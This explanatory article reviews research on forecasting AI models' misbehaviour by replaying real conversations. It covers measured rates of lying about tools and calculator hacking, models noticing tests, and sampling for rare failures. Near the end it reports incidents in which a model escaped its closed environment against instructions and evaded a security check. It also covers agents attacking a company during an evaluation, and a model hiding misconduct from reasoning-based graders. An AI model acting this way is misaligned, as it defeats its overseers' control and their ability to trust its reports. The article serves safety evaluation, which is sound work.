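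For a candidate model $X$ and current model $Y$, the simulated rate of failure $c$, written $r_c(X\to Y)$, is a forecast of $r_c(X)$, the rate once $X$ is in use.

Suppose a Wexcombe customer wrote that her pump had failed after three weeks, and the assistant wrongly refused a refund. To replay the conversation, developers delete the refusal and give the candidate model everything up to and including her message. They stop after the model's reply, because nobody knows what she would have written next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

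They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply best to the kinds of conversation they kept. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of failure, including hateful content and false claims of having finished a task. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases in the GPT-5 series.

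### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues looked at the 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next. Using simulation, they correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92 per cent), compared with 7 (54 per cent) using the hard prompts.

Nine of the thirteen cases come from the retrospective studies, so most of them did not test real forecasts. Three of the thirteen, two of them retrospective, concern extremist content. No model gave an unsafe reply to the hard prompts in that category, so those prompts predicted no change. Without these three cases, simulation scores nine out of ten and the hard prompts score seven out of ten. The hard prompts can't detect changes in extremist content, which is a real weakness. But the simulated rates for extremism were only about 1 in 100,000,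 so a handful of replies decided whether simulation got these cases right.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a factor,

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the forecast and $r$ the real rate, so a forecast of half the real rate is as bad as a forecast of double. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 across the releases. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies, with the rates for GPT-5.2, the model it followed in the study.

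| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The last row shows the worst error, a forecast for calculator hacking that was 21 times too low. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would hack the calculator as often as GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate that was off by a factor of only about three.

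That assumption turned out to be hard to beat. Before they looked at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had chosen a scoring rule,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate and $K$ of the $N$ real replies showed the behaviour. A lower score is better. Simulation did better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur by chance 66 per cent of the time. Errors on common behaviours weigh heavily in this score, and the large error on invented facts cancelled out the success with lying about tools.

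Williams and colleagues point out that simulation beat the old rates on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least half, and on only 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change, and an assumption of no change will inevitably do badly on those that did. A more useful measure is how often a forecast of a large change gets the direction right. In eight of the 20 categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least half. The direction was right in five of these, but in the other three (harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking) simulation forecast a fall and the rate rose. This comparison is stricter than the paper's measure of direction, which compares two simulated rates so that any error common to both cancels out. Still, a developer that relied on the forecasts would have been falsely reassured about three behaviours.

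The evidence for forecasts made strictly before release is weaker than the 92 per cent suggests. OpenAI registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not convincingly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13). It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. These clearly beat the hard prompts (p = 0.006). The team later corrected a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, which raised the p-value to 0.047. To their credit, Williams and colleagues published all three versions. They don't treat the result as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

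The audit for new failures has had only one real chance to find one. Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, and it found calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, and OpenAI already knew about it before the run.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because users send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation doesn't match the conditions in the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The replay used the right prompts, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. In ratios,

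$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{change in prompts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{imperfect simulation}}$$

Suppose a new assistant at Wexcombe promises forbidden refunds in 40 of every 100,000 replies. Replaying its own conversations gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, and replaying the previous assistant's conversations gives 8. The forecast of 8 is a fifth of the actual rate. Imperfect simulation accounts for a factor of 4 (40 against 10), and the change in prompts for a factor of 1.25 (10 against 8). If the older conversations had given 20, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the forecast would have been half the actual rate.

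For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging for the method because developers can improve their simulation software, even though they can't know which prompts users will send after release.

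The small effect of changed prompts may not hold for every release. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, so people probably used them in much the same way. A single model's failure rates also varied from week to week, typically by more than they changed when a new model was released. Changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which fits the evidence that the mix of users shifts over time.

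### Can models tell that a replay is a test?

Williams and colleagues compared evaluation awareness in replays and ordinary tests by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify GPT-5.2's conversations as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee its work.

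| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

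The classifier recognised between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the items in every group of standard tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Replays are much closer to real use than standard tests are. But the similar rates in the first column show only that the classifier labelled about the same share of replays and real conversations as tests. A model might still be able to tell the two apart. Models mentioned being in an alignment test even less often in replays than in real use. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggested that tool errors and unexpected changes to files make a model more likely to identify a conversation as a test, and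 that replays without simulated tools contain fewer of them.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Tools make a replay much harder. If Wexcombe's new assistant issues a refund during a replay, the payments system must not send any money, but it must still return a realistic response. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files that have changed since the original conversation.

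OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The model that simulated the tools could consult

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command got the same result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
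- network services, with permission to read but not to change anything.

GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to identify the real one. Without the extra information, it chose the simulation 11.6 per cent of the time. With all the extra information, this rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In replays of its own tasks done this way, GPT-5.4's rates of misconduct also roughly matched those in real use.

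These results suggest that OpenAI can fix much of the simulation problem, though GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the simulations, and a stronger model might notice flaws that it missed. The researchers also acknowledge that the original conversation helps less when the new model takes a different route. Dangerous new behaviour is quite likely to involve a different route, so the simulation may be least reliable for the behaviour that developers most need to predict.

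### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only developers have recent private conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

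Conversations with much older models can predict a new model's behaviour better than one might expect. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to its rate in real use. The new model produces the behaviour itself, so the old conversations only need to contain requests that bring it out.

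Some forecasts miss by much more than the average, though. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts fall within a factor of about eleven of the real rate, in either direction. For the six behaviours most closely tied to work with tools, such as false reports of what a tool returned, they say the forecasts were off by a factor of 37. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that they give for all eight kinds of misaligned conduct, and the two figures probably use different kinds of average. Larger errors for these behaviours aren't surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and in about 3 per cent of the sampled conversations the user writes only a greeting.

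Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. Eleven of these also appear in a ranking by Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating long, artificial conversations that tempt models to misbehave. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This could mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats is related to its conduct under pressure, or that both methods mainly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. The researchers don't know which. They also note that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. A second judge, also an OpenAI model, gave almost the same ranking.

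### Similar methods elsewhere

Companies that run customer-service assistants have developed related methods that are closer to what Wexcombe could use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system in which language models play the customers. Unlike a replay, this lets a conversation continue past the first reply, but the simulated customers tend to write more than real ones. The customer wrote no more than 50 words in total in 89 per cent of real conversations, compared with 22 per cent of simulated ones. The system's scores for four versions of an assistant had a correlation of 0.74 with their scores in real use. It ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, a random ranking would do at least that well one time in six.

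*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a new model repeats an old investigation using the recorded tool results, and the conclusions are compared step by step. This is safe and uses few resources, but the recordings have no result for a tool call that the old model never made. In *CARE* (2026), a new version must pass a fixed simulation test and an inspection of its conversations, then compete with the current version on live traffic, a stage that neither a replay nor a simulated customer can replace.

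### Failures too rare to appear

Replaying conversations can't say much about very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it doesn't appear at all in a random sample of one million is

$$\left(1-10^{-7}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$$

If a failure occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, a test sample of one million would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Yet a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

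The audit also has to notice a rare failure when the sample includes one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new type of failure that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. This allowed them to claim only that no new type occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. OpenAI gives a limit of about one in 200,000 messages for behaviours it already knows to look for. Grader errors add to the difficulty. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million will contain about ten false alarms and most likely no real case of the rare failure.

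A developer can find more failures in the same number of conversations if it knows which situations produce them. Suppose a failure happens only after a tool returns an error, and tools return errors in one conversation in a thousand. If the failure occurs in one in 10,000 of those conversations, a million of them would contain about a hundred failures. The developer then divides the rate it finds by a thousand to get the rate for all traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as a next step, and OpenAI has since announced LASER, a tool that uses classifiers to find the conversations most worth examining. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies ways to estimate the chance of an output too rare to sample, but so far only for single tokens. None of these methods helps with a failure that arises in a situation nobody suspects.

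### New tools and longer tasks

A replay can contain only situations that the old model reached. Before June, Wexcombe's assistant couldn't issue refunds, so it referred customers who asked for one to a colleague. The firm can replay those conversations with the refund tool switched on and count how often the new assistant pays when it shouldn't. But it can't learn from them what customers will write once they discover that a convincing story gets them £150 in seconds.

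Long tasks create the same problem without any new tool. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that when a small group of employees used a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had instructed the model to report its results only on an internal channel. The model instead spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment, then followed a public benchmark's instructions and posted the results on a public website. In another case, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on.

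According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped at such a barrier and returned to the user, so their transcripts end there. Having the new model write one reply from that point might show it trying again, but not what it would do over an hour of trying. Grading replies one at a time also works poorly for long tasks because, as OpenAI found, each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence wasn't.

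OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. It then replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reports no serious evasion in the several weeks since. The report gives no rates, and a replay of known incidents shows mainly that the safeguards work on those incidents. The report's most useful lesson is that monitored use by a small group found problems the tests had missed, while OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

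Tests based on incidents cover situations that past user traffic lacks, but models may recognise them as tests. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, and OpenAI then built a test that gives a model an extremely hard hacking task and a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation is contrived and that Astra's reasoning mentioned how its work would be graded in about half the runs.

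The improvement was much smaller in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. The LessWrong post adds that flags for milder misconduct hardly changed, and concludes that OpenAI has trained away particular failures without correcting the underlying tendency. That is possible, but a developer that tackled serious misconduct first would get the same pattern. OpenAI's system card gives a stronger reason for caution. The graders look for misconduct in the model's written reasoning, and Astra is both better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details in it. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misconduct becoming harder to see. Running the same graders on real use after release wouldn't settle this, because they would miss the same things.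 OpenAI would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, such as records of which files and accounts its agents accessed.
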